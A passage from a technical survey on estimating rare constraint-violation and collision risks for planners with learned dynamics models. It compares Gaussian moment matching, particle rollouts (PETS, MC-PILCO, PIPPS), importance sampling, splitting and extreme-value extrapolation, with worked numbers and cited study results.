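Many planners accept the excess caution of Boole's inequality because, under a Gaussian, it adds little to the safety margin. To keep the risk over a 50-step path below 0.1%, a planner can divide that risk equally, limiting each step to 0.002%. The required margin is then 4.11 standard deviations, up from 3.09 for a limit of 0.1% per step. Janson and colleagues note that this small increase can still matter if it closes a narrow passage, and that heavier tails would require a larger increase.

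### How two errors can give a plausible total

Boole's inequality gives an upper bound on total risk only if the step risks are correct or too high. In the offset example, 50 late steps with a nominal risk of 0.1% each add up to 5%, but the true risk at any one of those steps is 14.6%. The sum's double counting does not make up for the risk missed by redrawing the model error at each step.

Sometimes the error from moment matching nearly cancels the error from summing step risks. In the earlier wheel-slip example, the robot's sideways error is around 10 cm in 1% of runs. Suppose the robot drives alongside a wall for 50 steps with the same sideways error at every step. The table compares the true path risk with the sum of the 50 moment-matched step risks.

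| Distance to the wall | True path risk | Sum of moment-matched step risks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 1.0% | 14% |
| 5 cm | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 6 cm | 1.0% | 0.07% |

At 5 cm, the Gaussian underestimates the risk at each step by a factor of about 39, but summing the step risks counts each violating run 50 times. These errors nearly cancel, so the total of 1.3% looks accurate and slightly cautious compared with the true risk of about 1%. If the wall is 1 cm further away, the same calculation gives a total that is 14 times too low. If the wall stays at 5 cm but the software checks ten times as often, the total rises to 13%, which is 13 times too high. A match between predicted and observed path risk at one setting is therefore weak evidence that they will match at another.

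The same kind of cancellation may have occurred in the junction study by Polymenakos and colleagues, where the collision rate stayed within the permitted 10%. Two cars near the centre of a junction are likely to stay there for several steps, so the study's product of step probabilities probably counted some collisions repeatedly. This could have hidden underestimates of the risk at individual steps, and the overall collision rate cannot show whether it did. To find out, an engineer would have to compare the predicted risk at individual steps with the fraction of consistently sampled rollouts that violate the constraint at those steps, and separately count the rollouts that violate it at least once.

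## Replacing the Gaussian with particles

Particle methods pass many sampled states, called particles, through the learned model instead of a single Gaussian. A large set of particles can represent a distribution of any shape, so it can keep a long tail or a rare branch from one step to the next. Particle methods also introduce sampling error, which is large when violations are rare and particles are few.

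### From starting states to a count

For the warehouse robot, the calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a starting state from the range of states that the robot's sensors leave possible.
2. Draw one version of the dynamics, such as one function from a Gaussian process or one network from an ensemble, and keep it for the whole rollout.
3. Use the policy to choose an action, predict the next state and add freshly drawn process noise. Repeat this to the end of the horizon.
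4. Test the constraint at every step, and mark the rollout if it fails any test.
5. Do all this $N$ times and divide the number of marked rollouts by $N$.

In symbols, with $x_t^{(i)}$ for the state of particle $i$ at step $t$,

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[x_t^{(i)}\notin S\ \text{for some}\ t\le T\big],$$

where the bracket counts as one if the rollout leaves the safe set $S$ and as zero otherwise. Each rollout counts at most once, however many steps it spends past the line, so the estimate needs neither Boole's inequality nor a product of step probabilities. The forbidden region can have any shape.

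If the line is 115 cm ahead of the braking robot, about 49 of 10,000 simulated stops would cross it, give or take 7, whereas the moment-matched Gaussian predicts 9.

Sampling the starting state matters when the sensors are poor. *Do My Samples Help?* (2026) tested this with robots that push and balance objects and plan using a physics simulator rather than a learned model. Representing the uncertain starting state with a set of particles consistently worked better than using a single best estimate.

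Keeping one version of the dynamics throughout each rollout matters even more. If a program redraws the dynamics at every step, it again treats model errors at different steps as independent, and adding particles only makes the estimate converge to the wrong distribution.

### Trajectory sampling in PETS

Chua and colleagues named their method PETS, for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". At each control step, PETS generates candidate action sequences, sends 20 particles through its five-network ensemble for each sequence, and averages the reward over the particles. It repeats the search a few times, generating new candidates near the best ones each time, then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

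The paper describes two ways to assign networks to particles. In TS1, each particle draws one of the five networks at random at every step, while in TS∞ it draws one at the start and keeps it. TS∞ also separates process noise, which causes the variance among particles that share a network, from model uncertainty, which causes the variance between the networks' averages.

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ can change a risk estimate by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one of the five networks models the floor as slippery, and the robot crosses the line only if the floor stays slippery for ten particular steps. TS∞ gives a risk of 20%. Under TS1, a particle must draw that network at all ten steps, which has a probability of $1/5^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million.

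On unfamiliar inputs, the variance predicted by each PETS network sometimes collapsed to zero or grew without limit. Chua and colleagues therefore confined it to the range it had covered on the training data, which helped significantly. This prevents absurd predictions, but it also means that a single network cannot predict more process noise in an unfamiliar state than the most it predicted on the training data. Any further uncertainty has to come from disagreement between the five networks.

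The researchers compared trajectory sampling with three other ways of propagating uncertainty:

- Moment matching fitted one Gaussian to all the particles at each step and drew new particles from it.
- Distribution sampling fitted a Gaussian to the five networks' predictions for each particle separately, so the particles could still form groups.
- Expectation propagation carried forward only the mean.

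They combined these with several kinds of neural network and tested them on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and running with the half-cheetah, a simulated robot with 17 state variables. The choice of network mattered more than the propagation method. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart-pole, while more advanced propagation seemed to offer "only minor improvements". Moment matching was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on harder ones such as the half-cheetah.

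This is good evidence about average reward, which the experiment measured, but weak evidence about rare failures. A crash in one rollout out of a thousand barely changes the average reward, and a set of 20 particles will usually not contain it.

### What five networks cannot represent

As the number of particles grows, the TS∞ estimate approaches the average of the five networks' own risks, $(r_1+\dots+r_5)/5$. If a crash depends mainly on an unknown property of the dynamics, each network predicts a crash probability near 0% or near 100%, so the estimate can only be close to a multiple of 20%.

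Suppose 1% of the dynamics that fit the data lead to a crash and the other 99% never do. Suppose also that each of the five networks in an ensemble is an independent draw from these possibilities, which is optimistic because the networks learn from largely the same transitions. About 95% of such ensembles contain no network that predicts the crash, so they give a risk of zero. Almost all the rest contain one, so they give a risk of 20%. The average over many ensembles is the correct 1%, but an engineer has only one ensemble, and its estimate is never close to 1%.

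More particles do not solve this problem. With $M$ networks and $K$ particles for each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_b)}{M}+\frac{\mathbb E[r_b(1-r_b)]}{MK},$$

where $r_b$ is the risk under a randomly drawn network. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the second term. In the example, the first term alone gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, more than four times the risk itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the risk would take almost 10,000 networks.

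If none of the five networks represents a failure, its estimated probability is zero. Training each network on a different resample of the data cannot add a skid that the recordings do not contain. The networks may still disagree in unrecorded states, but nothing ensures that one of them will predict the failure that matters.

A Gaussian process isn't limited to a fixed number of alternatives, because a program can draw a new function for every particle. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off units in a neural network, can similarly give each particle its own network, because each pattern of switched-off units acts as a different one. This gives many more than five versions of the dynamics, although they all come from one trained network and can share its mistakes.

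### Particles and mixtures with Gaussian processes

*Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues, 2021) replaced PILCO's moment matching with particles. The method, MC-PILCO, simulates 400 particles through a Gaussian process, averages their costs and adjusts the policy to reduce the average. It works with any kernel, whereas PILCO's exact formulas restrict the choice.

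MC-PILCO was compared with PILCO and Black-DROPS on a simulated cart-pole, with 50 repetitions of five three-second trials. By the last trial, MC-PILCO had succeeded in all 50 repetitions and PILCO in 42%. Black-DROPS, which searches for policies without gradients, succeeded in 86%. The five trials together took MC-PILCO an average of 2,060 seconds and PILCO 1,692 seconds.

Particles account for only part of the difference. MC-PILCO also used a gentler cost function and applied dropout to the policy during optimization. Its success rate was 82% without dropout, and 70% when the cost function was also more sharply peaked. The PILCO result also depends on the setup, since Deisenroth and colleagues reported about 95% for moment matching in their own cart-pole tests.

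The run times come from programs in different languages, so their growth is more informative than the totals. PILCO's time per evaluation grew at least quadratically with the number of state variables, while MC-PILCO's grew linearly. Both times grew quadratically with the number of training points. On a graphics processor, MC-PILCO's time was almost constant over the particle counts tested.

Amadio and colleagues showed more directly what the Gaussian prevents in a further experiment, where they made the cart's starting position very uncertain so that the best direction for the first push depended on where the cart was. They tested each learned policy from nine positions between −2 and 2 metres. MC-PILCO's policy pushed left or right as needed and balanced the pole every time. PILCO's policy always pushed the same way and failed from the positions furthest from the centre, even though the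 researchers had picked a random seed for which PILCO learned successfully.

MC-PILCO corrects the shape of the distribution but not the dependence between steps. It draws each next state from the Gaussian process's one-step prediction without conditioning on the earlier draws, so a particle does not follow a single function sampled from the process. A risk estimate computed this way could still be much too low.

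The quadrature method of Vinogradska and colleagues needs no random sampling. Each fixed point $\xi_n$ in the state space, called a node, has a weight $\alpha_{t,n}$, roughly the probability that the state is near $\xi_n$ at step $t$. The next state's distribution is then a mixture of Gaussians:

$$p(x_{t+1})\approx\sum_n \alpha_{t,n}\;p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t=\xi_n).$$

The Gaussians stay the same throughout the rollout, so the program computes them once. Each further step only multiplies the vector of weights by a fixed matrix. A branch with a probability of one in a million can keep its weight, whereas 400 particles would almost certainly miss it. An engineer could also compute path risk by removing the weight on forbidden nodes after each step and summing the amounts removed, although Vinogradska and colleagues used the method only to predict rewards.

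The researchers also tested the mountain-car policies over 90 steps instead of the 30 used in training. Most of the policies learned with quadrature drove the car to the target and held it there, while those learned with moment matching typically failed to.

The number of nodes in a full grid grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Five nodes along each axis make 25 for two variables and 244 million for the unicycle problem's twelve. Vinogradska and colleagues use fewer by adding nodes mainly where simulated trajectories go. This works well for estimating an average reward, but it can leave the grid coarse around a rare branch that none of those trajectories entered. The method also applies the one-step prediction separately at each step, so it treats model uncertainty as independent between steps, as MC-PILCO does.

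Recent controllers based on Gaussian processes use samples to enforce constraints. *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes as Linear Model Predictive Controller with Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) does this for systems that obey known linear differential equations. It cuts off the part of the predicted Gaussian outside the limits and samples from the rest. In one experiment with three versions of the model, the constraint error was between 0.016 and 0.594 without sampling and zero with it. For the version with the largest constraint error, the restriction raised the control error from 0.13 to 0.34. The constraint error is zero because the method discards the forbidden part of the distribution, so the result shows that the planned trajectory respects the limits but does not measure how often the real system would violate them.

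Prajapat and colleagues instead require the plan to satisfy the constraints under every sampled function. To have at least one function within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the true one, with probability $1-\delta$, their theorem requires

$$N\ge\frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-(C_D+\phi(\epsilon))}\big)}$$

samples. $C_D$ bounds how far the true function can lie from the model's mean, and $\phi(\epsilon)$ grows as the tolerance shrinks. With $\delta=0.001$, an exponent $C_D+\phi(\epsilon)$ of 5 requires about 1,100 functions, and an exponent of 10 requires about 167,000. During operation, the controller discards functions that new measurements have ruled out.

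This guarantee covers whether a region contains the real trajectory, not how often violations occur. A violation count gives a probability only if the true dynamics are a typical draw from the Gaussian process. That assumption is stronger than the complexity bound the guarantee relies on.

### When a Gaussian helps learning

Particles can describe the future accurately and still make it harder to learn a policy. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen found this in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, which replaces PILCO's Gaussian process with a neural network. Their method, Deep PILCO, uses dropout to give each particle its own version of the network. At every step it fits a Gaussian to the particles and draws new particles from that Gaussian, and the researchers found this refitting crucial.

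On the cart-pole task, Deep PILCO matched PILCO's average cost within 26 trials and eventually reached 0.3, compared with 0.4 for PILCO. These are averages over only four runs. Deep PILCO's first 40 trials took 5.85 hours on a GPU, while PILCO's took 20.7 hours on a CPU.

Gal and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the refitting. The policy swung the pole up, held it for half a second and lost control. About half of the trajectories then went clockwise and half anticlockwise. The policy did not improve within 100 trials. Yet the raw particles predicted the split, matching trajectories from the true dynamics.

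Their explanation is that a Gaussian penalizes policies that split the trajectories. Suppose half of the predicted trajectories reach upright from one side and half from the other. The angles are a full turn apart, so the fitted Gaussian has its mean halfway between them, where the pole hangs straight down. Most particles drawn from this Gaussian have a high cost, which steers the optimizer toward policies that keep the trajectories together.

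The refitting harms a risk estimate by erasing the fork and by breaking the link between each particle's state and its version of the dynamics. In the unknown-offset example, a particle with a positive offset should drift upward for the whole rollout. But if it draws a new state from the shared Gaussian at every step, it loses its earlier drift. The standard deviation then settles at 3.58 instead of 10.5, even though each particle keeps its offset throughout.

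In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) kept PILCO's model but changed how it made predictions to find the cause of the learning problem. They traced it to the gradient, which tells an optimizer how the cost would change if each policy parameter changed. The usual way to compute this gradient from particles is to write each sampled state as a mean plus a standard deviation times a fixed random number, then differentiate through the whole rollout. If every step doubles a small difference, 30 steps multiply it by about a billion. Each particle then contributes an enormous gradient in an almost random direction.

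In Parmas and colleagues' cart-pole example, changing the policy parameters raised the variance of this gradient by a factor of about 400,000. They calculated that estimating the gradient accurately would then take about 400 million particles. But 1,000 particles were enough to estimate the average cost with a confidence interval narrower than the line on their graph. Refitting a Gaussian at each step made the gradient smooth again.

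They also developed a way to calculate the gradient without the refitting. It combines the usual calculation with one that uses only each particle's cost and how a policy change alters the probability of reaching that particle's state, giving more weight to whichever varies less. The table shows how often each method learned the task in 100 repetitions. The particle methods used 300 particles.

| Task | PILCO | Particles, usual gradient | Particles, Gaussian refit | Particles, combined gradient |
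|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, very little noise | 88% | 69% | 63% | 82% |
| Cart-pole, standard noise | 79% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Cart-pole, nine times the noise variance | 37% | 44% | 34% | 83% |
| Cart-pole, standard noise, either swing direction allowed | 73% | 15% | 68% | 48% |
| Unicycle | 91% | 80% | 96% | 94% |

The Gaussian methods did best on the cart-pole when the pole could swing up from either side, which fits Gal and colleagues' explanation. With more noise, both Gaussian methods got worse much faster than particles with the combined gradient. Parmas and colleagues think accumulated moment-matching errors are the most likely reason for PILCO's decline.

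MC-PILCO later succeeded with the usual gradient. Amadio and colleagues argue, contrary to *PIPPS*, that a less peaked cost and dropout in the policy are enough to make this gradient useful. Their cart-pole results support this for that task but do not show that the gradient stays well behaved in every system. The difficulty seems to depend on the cost function and the optimizer as well as the particles.

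Success at learning a task is weak evidence that a method's predicted probabilities are right. In one of the *PIPPS* experiments, Parmas and colleagues removed model uncertainty from the predictions, and the method still learned the cart-pole task 93% of the time. When Deisenroth and colleagues made a similar change to PILCO, its success rate fell to zero. Leaving out model uncertainty makes a risk estimate less trustworthy in both cases, whether or not the method still learns.

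An engineer can therefore use a Gaussian to find a policy and particles to measure its risk. Measuring the risk requires no gradient, so it avoids the problem that Parmas and colleagues found. A raw violation count would be a poor objective for gradient-based learning anyway, because a tiny policy change usually leaves the count the same.

The final measurement should use new particles. Suppose an optimizer considers 1,000 policies that all have a true path risk of 1%, and tests each with 400 independent particles. About 18 will show no violations by chance. If the optimizer picks one of these, its recorded risk is zero, but a fresh set of 400 particles will show four violations on average.

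### How many particles a small risk needs

If the true path risk is $r$, the probability that $N$ independent rollouts contain no violation is $(1-r)^N$. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the risk, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r(1-r)/N}}{r}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{rN}}.$$

If each rollout has a risk $r$ of violating the constraint, the expected number of violations in $N$ rollouts is $rN$. Estimating $r$ with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations, or about 100,000 rollouts when the risk is 0.001.

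When no rollout violates the constraint, the estimated risk is zero, but the true risk may be higher. The 95% upper confidence limit is the risk $r$ at which $N$ rollouts would have a 5% chance of producing no violations. Solving $(1-r)^N=0.05$ gives $r\approx3/N$ for large $N$, because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. The table applies these formulas to a true risk of 0.001. Its last column gives the upper limit when no rollout violates the constraint, using the exact formula for small $N$.

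| Particles | Used by | Chance of no violations | Relative standard error | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | PETS | 98% | 707% | 14% |
| 300 | PIPPS | 74% | 183% | 1.0% |
| 400 | MC-PILCO | 67% | 158% | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | | 5% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | | practically zero | 10% | 0.003% |

The particle counts in PETS, PIPPS and MC-PILCO were adequate for estimating average costs during learning, but they are far too small to verify a risk of one in a thousand. A planner that simulates each plan with 20 particles and rejects it if any particle violates a constraint will accept a plan with a 10% risk of violation about 12% of the time.

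Even 3,000 rollouts are barely enough to test whether a plan's violation risk is below 0.1%. To pass, a plan must have no violations, and a plan with half the permitted risk would pass only 22% of the time. With more rollouts, the test can allow a few violations and reject fewer good plans.

The $3/N$ rule also assumes that each rollout independently samples everything that is uncertain. With five fixed networks, 100,000 rollouts without a crash bound the average risk under those networks at 0.003%, but they don't bound the risk under other dynamics that fit the data. If crashes depend on the dynamics, the relevant $N$ is closer to the number of networks, and with only five the rule gives almost no assurance.

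Using more particles also does not reveal errors in the model. Amadio and colleagues trained two policies for a simulated cart-pole in which a filter delayed and distorted the velocity readings. One policy was trained with the filter included in the particle simulation, and the other without it. The two performed similarly in 400 rollouts of the learned models. On the simulated system itself, the policy trained with the filter succeeded in all 400 attempts, which puts its failure rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. The other policy failed in several attempts, and adding particles to a simulation without the filter would not have revealed this.

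The time needed for 100,000 rollouts depends mostly on the simulator. *Comparative Analysis of Sampling-Based Trajectory Optimization for Deformable Robots* (2026) reports about 215 rollouts per second on a GPU, so 100,000 would take nearly eight minutes. *Do My Samples Help?* reports running about 14,000 parallel simulations ten times a second for a pushing task, or 100,000 in 0.7 seconds. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports over 11 million trajectories per second on a laptop for an off-road vehicle, or 100,000 in 9 milliseconds. These controllers simulate different candidate plans and do not use learned neural models, so the figures show what the hardware can do rather than how fast a risk estimate would run.

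PETS provides a closer comparison. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) measured 578 milliseconds per control step for PETS on a laptop, for a simple navigation task. Each step evaluated five rounds of 350 candidate plans over a 15-step horizon. If each plan was evaluated with 20 particles, as in the original method, each step simulated 35,000 rollouts, and 100,000 would take about 1.7 seconds at that rate.

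That is fast enough to check one finished plan before running it, but too slow to check every candidate during planning. Checking 1,750 candidates with 100,000 particles each would take about 48 minutes per control step. A planner can instead search with few particles and use the large count only for the plan it selects.

Estimating a risk of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 million rollouts. That would take 12 minutes at the speed of the pushing simulator and more than five days at the speed of the deformable-robot simulator. Variance-reduction methods can reduce the number of rollouts by making violations more common in the simulation and correcting the estimate for the change.

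## Estimating probabilities too small for plain sampling

Three kinds of methods can estimate a very small risk with far fewer rollouts than plain counting. Importance sampling oversamples violations and gives each one a smaller weight. Splitting reaches a violation through a series of less rare events, and tail extrapolation infers the risk from near misses. All three can greatly underestimate the risk when a system can fail in more than one way.

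### Importance sampling

A rollout depends on random inputs: the starting state, the version of the dynamics and the process noise at every step. Let $x$ stand for all of these together and $p(x)$ for their probability density. Importance sampling draws $x$ from a different density $q(x)$, called the *proposal*, under which violations are common. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the risk unchanged,

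$$r=\int \mathbf 1[x\text{ fails}]\,p(x)\,dx=\int \mathbf 1[x\text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx,$$

so an average over $N$ draws from $q$ estimates it:

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[x_i\text{ fails}]\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

If the proposal makes a certain gust 100 times more common, a collision caused by that gust counts as one hundredth of a collision. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that gives some probability to every possible violation. The choice of proposal determines how much the estimate varies from run to run.

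The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4 is 0.0000317, or about 1 in 32,000. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. If the proposal is instead a normal with mean 4, half of the draws exceed 4, and each counts with weight $e^{8-4x}$, which is about 1/3,000 at $x=4$ and 1/163,000 at $x=5$. The variance of one weighted draw, relative to the square of the risk, is

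$$\frac{\mathbb E_q\big[\mathbf 1[x>4]\,w^2\big]}{r^2}-1=\frac{e^{16}\,(1-\Phi(8))}{(1-\Phi(4))^2}-1\approx4.5 .$$

Dividing by $0.1^2$ gives about 450 draws, a saving of a factor of 7,000.

Keeping the number of rollouts small is harder when each rollout is long, because the weight is a product of one ratio per step. Suppose the violation occurs when the sum of 50 independent standard normal noises is more than four standard deviations above its mean. Shifting each noise by $4/\sqrt{50}=0.57$ works exactly as well as the shift above, so 450 rollouts are still enough. But if the engineer doubles the standard deviation of all 50 noises, the average squared weight is $1.51^{50}$, or nearly a billion, and a few huge weights dominate any sum of them. *Effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, measures the effect of uneven weights by estimating how many equally weighted samples the weighted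 ones are equivalent to.

For a learned dynamics model, the proposal also has to shift the right kind of uncertainty. In the earlier example with an unknown fixed offset, the state's long-run standard deviation is 10.5, and most of that comes from the offset. For a limit of 42, four standard deviations away, the most likely violation combines an offset 3.8 standard deviations above its mean with process noise 1.2 standard deviations above its mean. A proposal that changed only the process noise would have to shift it by 13 standard deviations to reach the limit. Almost every violation it produced would have a negligible weight, and a thousand rollouts would typically give an estimate less than a billionth of the true risk.

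### Pushing the noise toward obstacles

Janson and colleagues built their proposal from the Gaussian approximation that they were trying to improve on. For a robot with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, their method works as follows:

1. At each waypoint, find the closest point of each nearby obstacle, measuring distance in standard deviations of the robot's position.
2. For each such point, shift the means of all the earlier noises so that the robot's expected position at that waypoint is on the obstacle. Of the many shifts that would do this, choose the most probable one, which is a least-squares problem.
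3. Combine the shifted distributions into a mixture, giving more weight to the collisions that the Gaussian approximation rates as more likely.
4. Simulate whole paths from this mixture, check them for collisions and reweight them.

They also used a *control variate*, a quantity that varies along with the one of interest and has a known average. If a sample happens to contain too much of the known quantity, it probably contains too many collisions as well, and the estimate can be corrected downward:

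$$\hat r_{\text{cv}}=\hat r-\beta\,(\hat h-\mathbb E[h]).$$

$h$ counts how often a path crosses flat boundaries drawn through the nearby obstacle points, $\hat h$ is its weighted average in the sample, and the data determine $\beta$. The exact average $\mathbb E[h]$ is a sum of Gaussian step risks, the kind of sum that overstated the path risk about twentyfold in the paper's tests. $h$ is still useful here because it only has to be correlated with collisions. The correlation was regularly around 0.8, which reduces the variance to $1-0.8^2=36\%$ of its original value.

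Janson and colleagues use this estimator in a planner that enlarges all the obstacles, finds the optimal path around them, estimates its risk, and adjusts the enlargement until the risk is near 1%. A complete planning run, which evaluates several paths, used about 2,000 particles on average in one two-dimensional problem and between 1,700 and 3,000 across all five problems. Plain sampling would need about 38,000 particles to place a single path's risk between 0.9% and 1.1% with 95% confidence. Part of the reduction came from stopping the sampling once it was clear whether a path's risk was above or below the target.

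The method assumes a point-shaped robot and linear dynamics. Schmerling and Pavone (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, extended it to a simulated airplane with nonlinear dynamics and a full body shape. They linearized the dynamics only to construct the proposal and simulated every rollout with the nonlinear equations. An inaccurate linearization therefore requires more samples but does not bias the estimate, as long as the proposal still covers the collisions.

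The proposal distribution was a mixture of ten distributions. Nine each pushed the airplane toward one of the nine most likely collisions, and the tenth was the original noise, included in case the others missed a collision. Many of the collisions overlapped. The three most likely were a wing strike at step 82, a wing strike at step 83, and a stabilizer strike at step 83, so weighting them by their separate probabilities would put too many samples on one event. The adaptive version corrects this by changing the mixture weights after every 20 rollouts to reduce the variance.

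The table shows averages over 30 trials of 1,000 rollouts each.

| Method | Estimated collision risk | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.471% | 0.209% |
| Fixed mixture | 0.416% | 0.048% |
| Adaptive mixture | 0.436% | 0.043% |

These figures give the adaptive mixture a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35% to 0.52%, compared with 0.06% to 0.88% for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 24 times as many rollouts to match that precision, but only about 12 times as much time, because computing the mixture's weights roughly doubles its time per rollout. Adaptation improved the average only slightly, but in one example run the fixed mixture twice drew a collision with a very large weight, which suggests that its proposal sampled that kind of collision too rarely.

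### Splitting and subset simulation

*Splitting* and *subset simulation* need no formula for a good proposal. They need a *score* that measures how close a rollout has come to a violation, such as the smallest distance between the warehouse robot and the line. Suppose the robot crosses the line in 1 of 10,000 rollouts. An engineer simulates 1,000 rollouts and keeps the 100 that came closest. Their worst member sets a threshold, perhaps 20 cm from the line. The engineer then generates new rollouts that all come within 20 cm, keeps the closest tenth of those, and repeats. With $F_1,\ldots,F_4$ for the successive events, the last of which is crossing the line,

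$$\Pr(F_4)=\Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\,\Pr(F_3\mid F_2)\,\Pr(F_4\mid F_3)=0.1^4=\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

For a standard normal variable, the four thresholds would be 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) uses the same chain and fixes the probability of each intermediate stage at a value below one half.

If each later stage keeps its 100 survivors and adds 900 rollouts, the whole calculation takes 3,700 rollouts. If the samples were independent, the relative standard error would be $\sqrt{4\times9/1000}=19\%$, and plain sampling would need about 280,000 rollouts to match it. The real error is larger because many samples in a stage are generated from the same few survivors. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per stage can make the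 result substantially inaccurate.

Splitting copies the state of a promising rollout partway through and continues each copy with fresh noise. Subset simulation slightly changes a surviving rollout's random inputs, reruns it from the start, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that preserves the correct distribution. This difference matters for a learned dynamics model if, for example, the main danger is an unusually slippery floor. Subset simulation can change the friction when it reruns a rollout, but splitting can explore only the friction values in the initial rollouts because every copy must keep its parent's friction.

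In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a learned simulator to supply the score when estimating the probability of week-long heat waves in PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. They trained a fast neural-network emulator on 100 simulated years, then ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel through July. At scheduled times, the emulator forecast how hot each simulation would become. The algorithm duplicated those with hotter forecasts, stopped others and adjusted the weights to compensate.

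The researchers could check the result against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. With only 400 simulations, their method gave accurate probabilities for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for heat waves as rare as about once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years event, the method needed over 100 times less computation by most of their measures. The exception was the variance of the estimate for France, where the reduction peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

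Splitting gives wrong estimates when the score is a poor predictor of the extreme event. When Lancelin and colleagues scored simulations by their current temperature, which says little about later heat, the estimated heat-wave intensities levelled off for events rarer than about once in 100 years, suggesting a maximum that does not exist. The emulator's own 50,000 runs gave wrong frequencies even for events expected about once a decade, so it could not replace PlaSim. It could still rank the simulations usefully, because ranking requires much less accuracy than estimating a probability. An engineer who applies splitting entirely inside a learned dynamics model has no physics model to correct such errors, and splitting steers rollouts toward extreme states, where training data are usually scarce.

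Splitting also has trouble with sudden events. If a storm develops and ends within hours, copies of the simulation made during it don't have time to diverge before it is over. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) deals with this by perturbing the simulation some time before the extreme event, and identifies that lead time as the main setting to choose. A similar problem arises when a wheel slips just before the line, because the distance to the line doesn't indicate the danger until it is too late to branch.

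### Extrapolating from near misses

Tail extrapolation uses ordinary rollouts. An engineer records the worst margin $M$ in each one, measured so that larger values are more dangerous, and fits a curve to the most dangerous few percent. Extreme-value theory supplies the curve. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which $M$ exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

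$$\Pr(M>u+y)\approx\Pr(M>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how fast the tail falls. The tail falls exponentially when $\xi$ is zero, falls more slowly when $\xi$ is positive, and ends at a finite maximum when $\xi$ is negative. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) cites several applications to vehicle safety, including one that validates estimates of collision frequency.

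The estimated probability is very sensitive to the shape parameter $\xi$. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rollouts pass a threshold 15 cm short of a wall, and the best fit has $\xi=0$ and scale $\sigma=2$ cm. With 500 excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.045. The table compares the best fit with fits whose $\xi$ is two standard errors away, with $\sigma$ adjusted to suit each $\xi$.

| Shape $\xi$ | Scale $\sigma$ | Estimated risk of reaching the wall |
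|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 2.18 cm | 1 in 900,000 |
| 0 | 2.00 cm | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.09 | 1.82 cm | 1 in 9,500 |

The data are compatible with all three, although the risks differ by a factor of nearly 100. Lancelin and colleagues found similar uncertainty when they fitted this distribution to sets of 400 PlaSim runs. The correct frequencies lay within the spread of the fits, but for events expected about once in 10,000 years, that spread was up to four times wider than the spread from their splitting method.

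That interval is also valid only if the near misses and the violations have the same cause. If a wheel slip throws the robot 10 cm sideways in 1 of 100,000 runs, 10,000 rollouts will probably contain no slip. The fitted tail then describes only ordinary drift, and neither the estimate nor its interval accounts for the slip.

### Savings and errors on robots and vehicles

One way to handle long rollouts is to choose the disturbance at each step based on the current state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained neural networks to output the mean and covariance of the disturbance for any state. They tested the method on a balancing pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and an F-16 fighter jet pulling out of a dive. The failure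 probabilities ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000, and the reference values came from 10 million plain simulations of each system.

With 50,000 simulations per estimate, the average errors were between −5% and +6%. On the pendulum, individual estimates varied by about 6%. Plain sampling would need about 14 million simulations, or 280 times as many, to match that precision. On the F-16, it would need about 30 times as many. The pendulum reference value is based on about 200 failures and has a standard error of 7%, so a bias smaller than that would not be detectable in the comparison.

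In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) applied importance sampling inside a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that transforms a standard normal distribution into a complicated one and can also run in reverse. They trained flows on the simulated outcomes of three systems and searched for failures in the simpler space of the normal distribution. The table gives the average error of their version based on the cross-entropy method, which fits a proposal iteratively. The last column gives the standard error that plain simulation would have with the same number of samples.

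| System | Reference risk | Samples used | Average error | Plain sampling's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
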